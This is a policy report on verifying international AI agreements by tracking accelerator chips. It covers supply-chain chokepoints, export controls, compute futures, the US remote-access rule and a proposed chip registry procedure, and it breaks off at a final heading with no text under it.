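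Avellar and Grunewald explain that foreign resellers of controlled chips are liable under American export rules. BIS can fine them on its own authority, but arresting them requires an indictment and usually extradition. Tracing a chip through a foreign company's records may be impractical without an agreement with that company's government.

American companies such as Nvidia and the server builders are liable for resold chips only if they know that the reseller intends to divert them. If they see warning signs in a transaction, they must ask questions, and they cannot deliberately avoid finding out. This gives BIS some control over the first sale and much less over the third or fourth.

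TSMC also has reason to take American rules seriously. In July 2025 it was under investigation over the Huawei dies and faced a possible penalty of more than $1 billion, according to Blablová and Rahman. The United States can create a checkpoint at home, as it did when it required H200 chips bound for China to be tested on American soil. But other chips can still go straight from Asia to a buyer in a third country.

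In addition to American law, a treaty between the United States and China would need Taiwan and South Korea to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most valuable factories. The packaging plants are in Taiwan, and two of the three HBM makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. TSMC would worry about its trade secrets, particularly if some of the inspectors were Chinese. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and might object to any treaty that gave Taipei a formal role. Inspections in South Korea would be diplomatically simpler but would cover only memory.

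Having only a few points that chips must pass also attracts sabotage. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers how a state might defeat controls built into chips. Opening and altering thousands of chips one by one would be too much work, but a hidden flaw added at the foundry or packaging plant could affect a whole production run. If a treaty relied on devices fitted at a single plant, each party would need some assurance that the other had not tampered with them.

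### Why it is easier to halt production than to follow the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten treat a halt to chip production as the last resort if tracking fails, and they are probably right that a halt would be technically easier than tracking. Chips can't be produced without dies, memory and packaging, so a government could stop production at a single stage, with the cooperation of one host country. Tracking, by contrast, has to work at every later stage, in every country the chips reach.

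Observing a halt in production is also easier than tracking chips. Satellite images and electricity use can confirm that a known fab has shut down, according to work that Ansari cites. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, or about 16,000 a day, and inspectors would have to track each one for as long as it worked.

Checks at these points would have to account for nearly every chip. Nvidia's 2026 output has the computing power of about 23 million H100s, or 23 million H100-equivalents (H100e). A tracking system that lost 1% of it would lose 230,000 H100e in a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so a system that tracked 99% of the output could still miss enough to train one.

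Halting the supply of one component may take well over a year to stop production, because buyers can stockpile it beforehand. Before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory. Epoch AI thinks this was enough for one to two million Huawei accelerators and expected it to last into 2026.

The damage from closing a stage of production depends heavily on which stage it is. Closing the advanced fabs would also stop production of a huge number of processors for other purposes. Closing the CoWoS lines would do enormous damage to AI but much less outside it. China could also retaliate. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in making chips, and banned exports of it to the United States in 2024, as Akimitsu describes. Gallium production scores 9,804 on the HHI, so China controls a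 point in the AI supply chain almost as narrow as ASML.

Above all, a halt stops permitted chips along with forbidden ones. It would suit an emergency, or an agreement to make no new accelerators, but most governments want the chips for hospitals, companies and their own armed forces. Any agreement that lets production continue has to deal with where the chips go.

### China's own supply chain

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026. They are far weaker than Nvidia's and will supply about 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's total. If Nvidia and Huawei were the only makers, a checkpoint that every Nvidia chip and no Huawei chip passed through would cover 80% of accelerators and 96% of computing power.

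Huawei still depends partly on the narrow points. About 510,000 of its accelerators in 2026 use foreign HBM, which it stockpiled or smuggled. Another 240,000 use HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC. The remaining 750,000 have no HBM and probably use slower memory that CXMT can supply in quantity. Data reaches their processors half as fast as in the 910C, so Huawei aims them at a part of inference where memory speed matters less. A checkpoint at the world's HBM makers would miss these chips, which are half of Huawei's output.

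Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028 if it had only Chinese HBM, around 1% of what Nvidia will probably make. China is unlikely to produce machines comparable to ASML's before 2030, which keeps SMIC's chips less dense than TSMC's. Under optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei might reach 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be far behind Nvidia that year, but between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia is making in 2026.

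For verification, the absolute amount matters more than the share. One million H100e a year would be enough for ten training clusters, each equivalent to 100,000 H100s, if a government brought the chips together and they worked well. It is doubtful that they work well enough yet. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software may well improve as more Chinese developers are forced to use it.

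Huawei's chips are a problem mainly for checkpoints outside China. An agreement that included China could place inspectors inside its supply chain, which is also narrow. Epoch AI's model assumes that CXMT makes ten times as much HBM as XMC. If there were no other producers, Chinese HBM would have an HHI of about 8,350, slightly higher than the world score for packaging. But because so many Ascend chips use memory other than Chinese HBM, inspectors would do better to start at the fabs. SMIC is the main one, but TrendForce reports that Hua Hong, which used to make older kinds of chip, has joined the move into advanced production under pressure from central and local governments.

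Export controls can slow these factories by withholding equipment, but they give the United States no access to any of them, so BIS cannot count what they produce.

### More plants in more countries

TSMC is building 25 fabs and packaging plants in 2026, 12 of them outside Taiwan, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026). It used to add five or six a year. The new plants don't lower TSMC's market share, so the HHI may stay the same while the number of sites grows quickly.

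More sites would need more inspectors, but this seems manageable as long as one company runs them, since it could keep one set of records and follow one procedure. The change of jurisdiction could matter more. A packaging plant in the United States would give American officials direct access. It would also give China a new reason to be suspicious, because the American government would have authority over a factory whose output it had promised to declare.

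New competitors to TSMC would complicate a checkpoint more than extra TSMC plants would. Akimitsu argues that the concentration in minerals comes from past investment in refining rather than from geology, so industrial policy can change it. The same is presumably true of packaging, which depends on equipment and experience. Governments that worry about relying on Taiwan have good reasons to pay for alternatives, even though each new company would make a checkpoint harder to run.

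Hidden chip factories are a more distant concern. Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. If weaker chips became enough to break an agreement, a smaller hidden factory might become feasible, though it would still be easier to find than a small hidden data centre.

### Keeping the chain narrow, or planning for its end

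Barnett calls the narrow supply chain "a governance asset" that states should preserve, because new chips would be much harder to track if many more factories made them. Barnett therefore recommends that governments restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, or at least let it spread only to countries that would probably comply with a future verification regime. By that standard, a new TSMC plant in a cooperative country does little harm, while a new fab in a country that refuses inspection could do a lot.

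Ansari agrees that concentration makes chip controls possible but warns against "building on a foundation it cannot control". Export controls may themselves reduce that concentration. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls speed up a rival's own innovation, while loose ones allow evasion. Huawei's turn to accelerators without HBM, little more than a year after the American controls on memory, is consistent with strict controls speeding up innovation. But China had wanted its own chip industry long before then, so the controls can't be the whole explanation.

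A government can combine the two positions by trying to keep the chain narrow while designing checks that would still work if the chain widened. The difficulty is time. Ansari reports an estimate that controls built into chips would need 18 months to four years of development, and another four years to become widespread enough. On that estimate, work that began in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, the leverage from concentrated manufacturing has eroded by about 2032. Although that scenario is not a forecast, its date roughly fits Epoch AI's view that China will lack its own advanced lithography until after 2030.

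Counting chips at a packaging plant requires no new kind of chip, so it could start much sooner. The benefit would also grow quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's yearly output to rise from 23 million H100e in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, roughly doubling each year. At that rate, each year's chips supply about as much computing power as those of all earlier years combined. A checkpoint that opened late would miss the older chips, but these would soon be a small part of the total. Losing a checkpoint would be more serious. If all new production bypassed it, within about a year half of the world's AI computing power would be in chips that no inspector had recorded.

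## Why an AI chip cannot be handled like a barrel of oil

A chip that bypasses a checkpoint can keep working for years, while refiners soon use up any oil that an inspector misses. Chips are easier to check than oil in some other ways, but the hardest difference to deal with is that people can use a chip remotely from another country.

### A chip keeps its identity

Once two sellers' oil has mixed in a tank, an inspector can only check quantities, by confirming that the starting amount, plus what arrived, minus what left, equals what remains. This check would miss a swap of 500 barrels for 500 others of the same grade. An inspector could detect the same swap with AI accelerators, because 500 serial numbers would not match the records.

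Being able to identify each chip helps a verifier a great deal. It makes a chip registry possible, and it lets an inspector who finds an accelerator in the wrong country trace it to the company that first bought it. If the inspector reads the serial numbers, the owner of two data centres also can't present the same chips as the stock of both.

But chips are nearly fungible for the people who use them. One H100 does the same work as another of the same version, so a developer who has to keep 1,000 registered chips idle loses nothing by using 1,000 unregistered ones instead. The inspector therefore has to account for every chip of a given type, and finding all the registered ones in place doesn't prove that there are no others.

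### A missed chip keeps working

If EIA's weekly count missed a million barrels of crude, the error would equal about an hour and a half of American refinery use at the 2019 rate. The next count would start again from the levels in the tanks, so the error would not carry over.

An accelerator that runs all year supplies 8,760 GPU-hours, or 43,800 over five years. If a checkpoint missed 100,000 chips in its first year and none afterwards, their owner would still have nearly all of them in the fourth year. If it missed 100,000 every year and each chip lasted five years, the hidden stock would grow to 500,000. A verifier therefore needs to know how many chips are in existence as well as how many pass through each year, and to add up the errors from several years.

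If output doubled every year, though, a hidden batch equal to 1% of the first year's output would be about 0.03% of all the chips made over five years. That would reassure a government worried about its rival's share of the world's computing power. It would be less reassuring under an agreement that banned training runs above a fixed size, because the hidden chips could still do as much computation as before.

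On balance, the durability of AI chips probably hurts the verifier. It gives inspectors more time, because a smuggled chip may still be running when an invoice or an informer leads somebody to it three years later, whereas burned oil is gone. But the cheat has the use of the chip during those three years.

### What $1 million buys

Chips are also far smaller and lighter than oil of the same value. The comparison below uses round prices of $70 for a barrel and $500,000 for a server with eight B200 accelerators.

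| | Crude oil | B200 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Amount for $1 million | About 14,300 barrels | Two servers, with 16 accelerators |
| Volume | About 2,270 cubic metres | About 0.4 cubic metres |
| Weight | About 1,900 tonnes | Under 300 kilograms |
| Transport | Some 70 road tankers | One van |

Oil takes up roughly 6,000 times as much space as AI servers of the same value. If oil cost $100 a barrel and servers were half the price, the oil would still take up about 2,000 times as much.

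Large amounts of oil need tanks, ships or pipelines, which are hard to conceal. Servers can travel as ordinary freight and be stored in an ordinary warehouse. All 5.9 million chips expected from Nvidia in 2026, if installed in servers of this size, would fill less than half the space of the oil in one large supertanker, which carries about 2 million barrels.

Chips are small, which makes them hard for inspectors at ports and borders to find among a huge amount of other freight. Their size is not a problem at the factory, where a few rooms may hold a week's production. Chips are also easier to detect in use. A server with eight B200s draws about 14 kilowatts at full load, so a large cluster needs a substantial power supply and cooling. Chips are hardest to find between the packaging plant and the data centre, whereas oil is fairly easy to follow in transit, by pipeline or tanker.

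### Futures on computing power

Exchanges are now trying to trade computing power much as they trade oil. *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?* (Kutler, 2026) reports that CME Group's head, Terry Duffy, calls computing power "the new oil of the 21st century". The contract terms the exchanges have chosen are good evidence of how far one GPU-hour can replace another.

CME Group and the data company Silicon Data have designed two contracts, one based on the hourly rent of an H100 GPU and the other on that of a B200. According to CME Group's *Compute Futures*, each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU running for a month. At a rent of $3 an hour, a contract would be worth $2,190. Traders could buy contracts for any month up to three years ahead.

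The contracts settle in cash. Suppose a developer expects to rent 100 H100s in March and buys 100 March contracts at $3 an hour. If Silicon Data's index is at $3.50 when the contracts settle, the developer receives 50 cents for each of 73,000 GPU-hours, or $36,500. The developer then rents chips from any provider and puts the money towards the higher rent.

CME planned to start trading the contracts on NYMEX on 5 October 2026, but the CFTC has delayed them twice. On 21 September the regulator cited "novel or complex" issues and extended its review by 45 days, according to *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界. In November it decided to take at least 60 more days, according to a Financial Times report relayed in the same site's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026). The contracts have not traded and are unlikely to do so before early 2027.

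People can already trade on GPU prices at Kalshi, a prediction market. Duffy has questioned why CME's contract needs such a long review when Kalshi offers something similar (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

Other companies have similar plans. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, announced in May that it would base futures on a price index from Ornn, another company that runs a GPU marketplace. Architect Financial Technologies has bought a regulated exchange and intends to list futures and options there on the cost of computing with chips from several makers.

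Architect's ComputeConnect resembles delivery at Cushing more closely, since it offers delivery of real capacity. But a buyer of GPU-hours only gets access to a provider's machines for a time. The buyer never owns the chips and can't take them away, as a buyer of oil at Cushing can take the oil.

### Many goods under one name

Oil that meets the WTI specification will suit most buyers of WTI, but an "H100 hour" is a much looser description. Nvidia sells the H100 as a card for ordinary servers and as a module for dense eight-chip servers, and the standard module reads its memory about two-thirds faster than the original card.

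The connections between chips can matter even more, because thousands of accelerators constantly exchange results in a large training run. A thousand H100s supply a thousand H100-hours every hour wherever they are, but a thousand with fast links in one building can do work that a thousand scattered over fifty buildings would do very slowly, if at all.

Rental terms also differ. An on-demand customer can start and stop at will. A spot customer usually pays less but may lose the machine at short notice, and a customer who reserves capacity for a year may get a lower price. Ty Greenberg, a compliance firm executive whom Kutler quotes, adds that computing power varies by region and provider, and concludes that it has no single, readily observable price.

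CME deals with some of this variety by limiting the index to one model of chip at a time, rented on demand from "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. The index excludes the hyperscalers, giant cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which hold much of the world's AI computing power. It therefore tracks prices in a fairly small part of the market.

Another obstacle to a delivery hub is that GPU-hours can't be stored. A trader with a tank can buy oil in February and deliver it in March, which stops the March price from rising far above the February price plus the cost of storage. 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货* that a GPU-hour disappears if nobody uses it. A provider can store a chip, but can't save its unused hours for later delivery.

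A physical contract is still possible. It could name a chip, a network, a data centre and the date on which the seller would provide access. But the more precisely it described the service, the fewer providers could supply it and the fewer customers would want it. A contract based on an index avoids that problem because each customer can rent whatever suits them.

### The regulator's questions

In August 2026 the CFTC asked the public how it should treat futures on computing power. Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down*, explain that the request proposed no new rules. The CFTC suspected that computing power might not yet be fungible, standardised or liquid enough for futures. It thought that, to meet its rules, a market would probably need standard terms for both the index and any computing power sellers had to deliver. By 29 October it had more than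 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

Much of the request concerns manipulation. Some price indices rely partly on rates that providers post themselves, so a provider might move the index by changing its posted rate or by steering capacity towards or away from a marketplace. Changing a posted rate could cost much less than buying millions of barrels of oil, which the traders whom the CFTC accused of manipulating WTI in 2008 had to do first.

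Don Wilson, the founder of the trading firm DRW, says that Silicon Data's indices are hard to manipulate because they draw on many neoclouds and on a sister company's marketplace. Wilson has a stake in the indices because DRW invested in Silicon Data and he co-founded the marketplace. Using many sources does make it harder for one provider to move an index, but the index may still not represent the private deals that account for most of the market's value.

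The CFTC asked how much computing power is available at the places that set the price, and how to measure it. Larsen and colleagues think there is no settled answer. At Cushing, the exchange has a fairly good idea of how much oil is in the tanks when it sets limits on traders' positions. To set such limits for computing power, the financial regulator would first need some of the same information that an arms inspector wants.

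Futures might help verification indirectly. Greenberg notes that nobody has to report deals in computing power, so there is no public dataset on which to base a price index. If regulators made providers report their rentals so that futures could have a reliable price index, the reports could also show who was renting large clusters.

### Electricity as a closer comparison

Computing power is more like electricity than oil. Electricity is expensive to store in bulk, and many electricity futures settle in cash. An electricity hub is often a set of points on the grid rather than one town. The grid operator calculates a price at each point and publishes the average, which a futures contract can use for settlement.

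This works for electricity without tanks because the grid operator has to keep supply and demand in balance at every moment and meters the power entering and leaving the network. An inspector could learn a lot from the operator. No one has a comparable view of computing power, which many companies sell through separate data centres under private contracts.

An electricity customer also needs a line to the power station, and a very long line would lose much of the power. But a customer can rent a GPU on another continent over the internet.

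### Using a chip from another country

Oil stored in Oklahoma has to be shipped to China before a refinery there can use it, but a developer in Shanghai can rent servers in Malaysia, send them code and data, train a model and download the result. Even a very large model might be only about a terabyte, which fits on a matchbox-sized drive. The chips stay in Malaysia, so every record of their location remains correct.

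The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For years, a company could therefore need a licence to send a chip to China, while a data centre elsewhere could rent a Chinese customer remote access to the same chip without one.

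A rule in force since 19 November 2026 brings the treatment of remote access closer to the controls on physical shipments, according to BIS (2026). It regulates the supply of chips to data centres rather than banning rentals directly. A supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). These are companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

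"Significant" means an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s or 330 of the faster B200s. Either is less than a tenth of the 10,000 chips at the bottom of Barnett's range for training a leading model.

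Suppliers and data centres now need answers to questions like these:

1. Who ultimately owns the customer? A firm registered in Singapore may have a parent in Beijing. The rule calls for "robust due diligence" on customers, including indirect ownership and control, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

2. How much computing power do such customers receive? A data centre may have 50,000 accelerators and rent 500 or 5,000 of them to Chinese companies. The answer is in its contracts and usage records.

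3. Which sites work together? The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share resources and workloads as one. Two identical buildings may count together or separately depending on how their network runs.

4. Has the use changed? A data centre that starts with local customers and later rents to Chinese ones above the threshold can fall under the rule, even if nobody has touched the chips.

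Inspectors could not answer these questions at any physical checkpoint. Even inside the data centre, they could read every serial number and still not know who was logged in. They would have to rely on company registers, contracts and the provider's own systems, and a determined customer might try to use a shell company to hide its identity in any of these.

Sometimes even the customer's identity isn't enough to tell whether a licence is needed. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The same company using the same chips might therefore need a licence or not, depending on the software it ran.

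The rule also tightens physical controls by requiring exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Here too, a customs officer would have to know who controls the recipient as well as what is in the crate.

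It is too early to say how well the rule works, because data centres that already provided significant computing power to the companies concerned have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That suggests the rule is already deterring business, though the delays may be temporary.

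SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may train models at home and run inference in foreign data centres. Inference is easier to split across sites than training, because separate copies of a model can answer different users. A developer that needed 10,000 H100s for inference could spread them over 14 unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at each, as long as those sites had few other Chinese customers.

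Remote use makes a physical checkpoint less effective, but it gives governments another means of control. A cloud provider can cut off a customer within minutes and has records of how much each account used, whereas a seller can't take back an exported chip. If a government has authority over the provider, and the provider knows its customers, renting out compute may be safer than selling chips.

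The parties to a treaty would have to decide which country a rented chip's computing power counts toward. If they counted by territory, a Chinese company's servers in Malaysia would be treated as Malaysian. If they counted by user, as the American rule does, a registry of each chip's owner and location would also have to record who uses it.

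## Registering and testing chips at a checkpoint

A chip registry would list each chip's identity, owner and declared location, and its keepers would update it whenever the owner or location changed. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) gave an early account of why governments might need one. In Shavit's scheme, chips log traces of their activity, and inspectors read the logs of a random sample. Inspectors first need a directory of every chip and its owner, because the sample would be unreliable if owners could keep some chips out of it. Shavit proposes that an international consortium maintain the directory, because no single government could monitor the whole supply chain.

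*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into several tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that developers describe their declared computing truthfully, that this computing follows the rules, and that it accounts for all use of known data centres. They also have to establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered stock of chips. A registry helps mainly with this last task, because even a perfect one would not show what anybody was computing.

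Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to registering buildings, and they show how easily a government could hide a modest cluster. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres have more than 10 megawatts, so a government could put the cluster in an existing one. More than 80% of data centres' electricity goes to work other than AI, so inspectors visiting every large data centre would find no accelerators in most of them. Some of these data centres would also house a government's classified networks.

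This reasoning is convincing for new chips, but Shavit accepts that inspectors could not reliably detect a forbidden training run small enough to use only older, unregistered chips.

Two proposals from 2025 set out rules for such a directory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs and track the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry of chip production and a record of each chip's later owners. Together with Shavit's design, these proposals suggest a six-step procedure.

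### 1. Define which chips count

The draft treaty leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex. Its main rule would require any group of chips that shares a building or a fast network to be in a declared facility if the group has more than 16 H100e of computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. A standard server with eight H100s is at half the limit, while one with eight B200s has about 18 H100e and exceeds it. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which would take 16 H100s about two years.

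Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that standards agencies and chip-producing countries agree on performance tests such as MLPerf, which measures how fast hardware completes standard AI tasks. These tests measure a chip's actual performance, but the results also depend on software, so better software might push a chip over the threshold after it is sold.

Any definition would need regular revision. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a job that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. Lowering the threshold to keep up would eventually cover gaming cards in people's homes, which would seriously invade their privacy.

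A designer could also cheat by selling a chip with some functions switched off that the buyer knew how to switch back on. Inspectors would have to test samples rather than rely on the data sheet.

### 2. Record each chip's identity

The best place to record identities is probably the final test after packaging, when the manufacturer already powers up each accelerator to check that it works. Factory staff could record them while inspectors watched. Most of this would happen in Taiwan, whose political status complicates any treaty. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

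The simplest identifier is a serial number, but a cheat can print the same number on two chips. A secret key inside the chip is harder to copy, and the registry would hold the matching public key. An inspector would send the chip a random number, the chip would sign it with its secret key, and the inspector would check the signature against the public key. A chip without the right secret key could not produce a valid signature.

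H100s already contain such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. Anyone who extracted the key could make another chip pass as the original. China would also have to trust that an American designer had not kept copies of the keys. Shavit recommends open-source designs for the chip's security components, so that distrustful governments can look for back doors. But Baker and colleagues still list producing thoroughly vetted designs of this kind as an unsolved technical problem.

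A registry doesn't have to wait for them. Scher and Thiergart think that governments with the political will could set up a registry of chips' owners and locations in less than a year. Inspectors who check a chip in person can rely less on its electronic identity.

Recording a chip's serial number takes little time, but a complete registry would reveal how many chips each company had bought. Governments could limit this disclosure by letting inspectors look up individual chips while other users saw only totals. Duplicate serial numbers would quickly show up as errors. The registry would not reveal chips that the factory never recorded, so inspectors also need to compare the number of registered chips with the materials used to make chips.

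### 3. Compare the count with the wafers and memory

Inspectors can also check the accelerator count against the number of memory stacks, as the supply chain allows. But some packages fail, and a plant could exaggerate its failures to hide working chips. The table gives an example in round figures for a plant that uses two dies and eight HBM stacks in each accelerator.

| | What happened | What the plant reports |
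|---|---|---|
| Dies on 1,000 wafers | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Working dies (70%) | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| Packages started | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| HBM stacks used | 168,000 | 168,000 |
| Packages that failed | 1,050 (5%) | 2,100 (10%) |
| Finished accelerators | 19,950 | 18,900 |

The plant has hidden 1,050 accelerators, although its reports of wafers and memory are accurate. An outsider would find it hard to tell its false report from an honest report of a month when many chips failed. If the failure rate for the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia is expected to produce in 2026 were uncertain by two percentage points, roughly 120,000 chips would be unaccounted for. That is more than Barnett's upper estimate of the number needed to train a leading model.

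Inspectors can close most of this gap by counting the scrap. Under the draft treaty, a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission. If the same rule applied inside the factory, the plant in the example would have to hand over 2,100 failed packages but would have only 1,050. It might make up the difference with dummies, so inspectors would need to examine some of the scrap as well as count it.

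They would also have to count failed dies. A fab that reported that 65% of its dies worked, when 70% did, could send 3,000 good ones to another packaging plant. For this reason, monitoring under the draft treaty starts at fabrication and includes memory production, packaging, testing and assembly.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that chipmakers log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger. Inspectors would compare the entries with factory output, customs documents and the purchase records of large cloud companies. The ledger would stop people from changing an entry later, but a plant could still enter a false number. Most of the benefit would come from comparing the records of companies that had no reason to lie for one another.

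This step probably reveals the most confidential information, because failure rates are commercially valuable. Inspectors could learn less about failure rates by staying at the factory gates. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving certain former missile plants, and X-ray some of them, if the vehicles were large enough to carry a banned missile. Checking only large vehicles could miss accelerators, though, because an accelerator fits in a bag. Scher and colleagues add that it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip can do.

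Employees may notice cheating that inspectors miss. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews, which are fairly simple and need no new technology. How well these work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. Diverting thousands of tested chips might require help from several departments, but a government could keep many workers quiet by threatening their families.

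### 4. Seal and ship

Plant staff would pack the chips and send the registry a list of their numbers, and an inspector would put a numbered seal on each crate. The next holder would check the seal and the contents before signing for them. In Shavit's design, the most recent holder is responsible for any missing wafers or dies. The same rule could apply to finished chips, which would give each company a good reason to check what it received, just as a buyer at Cushing has a reason to check for watery crude. The rule would fail if the sender and the receiver colluded.

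Seals show roughly where a theft happened, though they don't prevent it. If a crate left Taiwan with its seal intact and arrived in Mexico with the seal broken, investigators could concentrate on that journey. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities, so the method can work on a large scale.

Chip crates would have to be opened more often than most nuclear containers. Customs officers may want to look inside, and server manufacturers have to remove the chips to install them. An inspector would have to reseal the crate after a customs check. At the assembly plant, staff would record which chips went into which server, and a new seal on the server could replace the one on the crate. Most of the delay would come from waiting for inspectors, so busy plants would need them permanently on site.

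### 5. Log every transfer

The draft treaty would give governments 120 days to register every group of chips above the 16 H100e limit, listing the location, type, quantity and serial numbers where available. They would then update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone planning to move AI chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body, and inspectors could watch the move.

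If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, 14 idle days cost about $1,000 per chip, or $10 million for 10,000 chips. The real cost should be much lower, because an owner can give notice while the chips are still running or before the factory has finished them. Buyers may worry more that the United States or China could block a sale for political reasons unrelated to the treaty. The draft presumes approval for sales between members, but either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

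Small groups of chips are the main weakness. The draft asks governments only for "reasonable efforts" to notice when somebody assembles a large cluster from small purchases. A cheat could collect 10,000 H100s by buying 625 lots of 16. Shavit would also exempt individual buyers who held a small fraction of all chips. Registering every sale would close this gap, but it would mean far more paperwork and less privacy.

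A false entry might show up if two owners claimed the same chip, or if a seller reported a sale and no buyer did. The conflict could take up to 90 days to appear if the parties updated the register only as often as the draft requires. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest denying firmware (built-in software) updates to owners who break the rules, which would give buyers a practical reason to register.

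### 6. Confirm that the chips arrived

The data centre's staff would scan each delivery, and the registry would compare the numbers with those on the sender's list. An inspector would then check some of the chips in person. The main drawback for the owner is having to let foreign inspectors into a building that may hold valuable models and private data.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of the entries in a registry are false, a random check of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one, since the chance that all 300 are true is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If only 0.1% are false, the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks. That is still manageable, but 0.1% of the world's 20 million or so leading AI chips is 20,000, which could be enough to train a leading model.

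The owner might still move the chips after the inspector left, which is why governments are interested in checking locations remotely.

### The H200 trial

No government has yet tried the whole procedure. The closest trial began on 15 January 2026, when the United States opened a licensed route for exporting Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent laboratory to test the chips in the United States before they are exported.

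The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, but the B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. BIS used to presume it would refuse a licence for chips below these limits. It now decides case by case if the exporter meets the conditions.

The laboratory has to review every shipment, but it can test just a representative sample of the chips. It chooses the sample itself, and the rule sets no minimum size. It then certifies that the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed are no higher than the licence application states.

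The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, and no company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo may control it. It can't have a financial stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the export except its testing fee. BIS can disqualify it at any time and for any reason, and the exporter must then find another laboratory.

A volume cap limits a product's sales to China and Macau to 50% of its sales for use in the United States, measured by total processing performance since launch. For example, if Nvidia had sold 400,000 H200s to American users, it could sell up to 200,000 to China and Macau. The exporter must supply the figures and show that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.

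Under the remaining conditions, the buyer must screen its customers and keep military users and other forbidden parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must describe the buyer's screening and physical security to BIS, and list the intended remote users from China and seven other countries. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that nobody will pass models trained on them to users not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees.

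The chips have to come through the United States because the easier terms apply only to exports from there. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments to China from other countries. An H200 packaged in Taiwan therefore has to cross the Pacific twice to reach China.

It also incurs a tariff on the way. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes a 25% tariff, in force since the same day, on a narrow set of chips imported for use outside the United States. According to EY (2026), the order allows no refund on re-export, so importers usually can't recover the tariff when they send the chips on. On a $30,000 chip, the tariff would be $7,500. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can tax these chips as imports when they arrive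 for testing.

### What came of it

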